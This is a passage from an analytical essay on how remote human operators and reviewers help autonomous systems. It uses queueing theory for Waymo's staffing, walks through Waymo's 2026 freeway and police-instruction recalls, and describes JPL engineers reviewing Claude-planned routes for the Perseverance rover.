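Waymo's report doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars sends ten requests a minute, and each takes an operator 30 seconds. On average, five operators are then busy. If the requests are independent, a standard result from queueing theory, the Erlang C formula, gives the chance that a car has to wait:

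W = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

Here a is the average number of busy operators and c is the number on duty. The formula assumes that answer times vary randomly around their average. If an average of 5 operators are busy and 10 are on duty, 3.6% of cars wait, and the average wait over all cars is 0.2 seconds.

Larger fleets seem to need even fewer operators per car, because some cars need help while others don't. A fleet of 4,000 needs only three times as many operators as the smaller fleet for its cars to wait for help less often.

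Now suppose the power fails and 30% of the cars ask at the same moment.

| | 1,000 cars | 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Operators on duty | 10 | 30 |
| Cars that wait on an ordinary day | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Requests when the power fails | 300 | 1,200 |
| Requests answered per minute | 20 | 60 |
| Time until the last of these cars has an answer | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

The larger fleet does better on ordinary days but worse in the power cut. Its staffing relied on requests being independent, which they were not during the power cut. Answering all 300 of the smaller fleet's requests within a minute would take 150 operators, about 145 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

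The simple rule for when to ask also fails in a power cut, because it treats the delay as fixed when each car's request actually makes the other cars wait longer. A confirmation worth requesting when the operators are idle may not be worth it when 300 cars are in the queue and the car already has a sensible default.

It would be better for one person to answer for all the cars. An operator who recognises the outage could confirm once that cars should treat dark signals in the area as four-way stops, and the system could send that answer to every car. But a wrong answer would also reach every car. During the San Francisco outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where the four-way-stop rule would have been wrong. A shared answer therefore needs exceptions that each car can detect for itself.

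Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), "What if this had been an earthquake?" An earthquake could block roads and damage phone networks as well as traffic lights, so one shared answer would resolve fewer of the cars' requests for help, and some cars might be unable to send them.

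### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents of 2026 were a different kind of failure, because many of the cars seem not to have detected a problem. The table draws on *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in July. It also draws on two accounts of a second recall, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

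| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume on 25 June |
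| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents. | Released an update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered coned-off lanes. | Removed freeway trips nationwide, after California's ban, and filed a recall |

The July filing gives two possible causes for the May entries: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding some other freeway hazard. A car that doesn't recognise the zone has no reason to ask a person for help, while one avoiding another hazard has a reason to ask but has already ranked its options and is moving at speed. The filing doesn't mention any car consulting a person before entering a zone.

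An earlier recall shows the ranking problem more clearly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it possibly couldn't cross, and then slow down without stopping. The software could represent the flood but responded to it wrongly, so adding a variable would not have helped.

Waymo's June remedy addressed both causes. The cars got better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and slowed down when they might be in one. The company also made changes to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more once a car had entered a zone. Advance notice makes the best use of human knowledge, because people schedule planned closures before work starts and a car that has the schedule can take another road. Remote staff may get a car out of a zone,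 but only after it has entered.

The repairs also show why a repaired model needs new tests. In April, the cars missed signs at the ramps. In May, they entered closed lanes from the next lane by driving between the cones. Responding better to ramp signs would not necessarily prevent that. More closed-lane entries followed about three months after freeway service began to resume. None of the fixes covered every way into a closed lane, though each may have prevented other incidents.

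California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson, quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the recent encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy in late November. In the meantime, keeping all 4,488 recalled cars off freeways is a hard constraint that makes trips slower but does not require anyone to find the fault first.

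### Instructions from the police

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco caught up with a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that highway patrol cars create these breaks by switching on their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris further on. The Waymo car tried to get past. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

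Hogan hadn't heard of traffic breaks before moving to California either, but slowed down and stayed behind the police when first encountering one. A driver who doesn't know what a traffic break is can still do the right thing by being cautious around police cars that are being driven strangely. The officers right in front of the car had the knowledge it lacked, but the software didn't treat their driving as an instruction, so they had to enforce it by getting in the way.

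The second November recall concerned intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

In this case the human help arrived on time and the car used it. The car's likely mistake was to let the instruction lapse when the officer disappeared from view. An order to wait should last until the officer waves the car on or there is good evidence that the officer has left, which a passing van that blocks the view for three seconds does not provide.

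Waymo finished a fleet-wide update for hand-directed intersections on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Such an update gives every car the same correction, but the company still has to check whether it worked. In December 2025, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had received new software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

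### What the crash figures leave out

Rivers cites the recalls alongside Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fleet can have very few crashes and still behave badly in situations that are rare or end harmlessly. Crash statistics don't include the closed-lane entries, which caused no collisions, or cars that block an intersection without hitting anything.

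The crash comparison also can't show how much the remote staff contribute. It compares human drivers with the whole service, which includes the software, the remote agents, the roadside teams and the company's decisions about where the cars may drive. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on their combined safety. That is right for a regulator deciding whether to allow the service, but someone deciding whether to hire more agents needs to know what would have happened without the agents.

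The incidents don't settle that question either. Some replies were late during the power cut, but nobody has published how many replies on ordinary days stopped a car from making a mistake.

Waymo could estimate this from its own records. For each past request, it could simulate what the car would have done without the agent's answer. Suppose that in 10,000 requests the car would have made the same choice 9,700 times, a worse choice 280 times and a better one 20 times. The agents would then have improved 280 decisions and worsened 20, and the cars might not need to ask in cases like the other 9,700. The method would still miss every gap that the cars didn't ask about.

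### Two drives on Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) help the Perseverance rover by sending it instructions before each drive, because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars and nobody can steer it live. In December 2025, they had Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, plan the route for two drives. Claude used orbital images and slope data to choose waypoints. According to JPL, the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

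The engineers reviewed the plans first, and Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes. At one point the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The engineers had pictures from the rover's cameras that Claude had not seen. These showed the ripples more clearly, so the engineers divided that stretch of the route more finely. They also ran the commands through a detailed simulation of the rover before sending them.

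The engineers checked Claude's whole plan, so Claude didn't have to notice that it lacked information or ask for it. They had ground-level images that Claude hadn't been given, whereas the volunteers who proofread an agent's currency exchange had no such extra knowledge. The engineers' correction applied to only one stretch of one drive. Giving Claude the images next time would be a more lasting fix and would leave the engineers with less to add. Both drives succeeded, but the unedited route might have succeeded too.

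Waymo couldn't review its plans this way. Its cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, and reviewing each ride's plan for five minutes would take over 33,000 hours a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide fewer than 12,000 hours in that time. Even with enough staff, a route approved at the start of a ride could be out of date by the time the car reached a traffic break.
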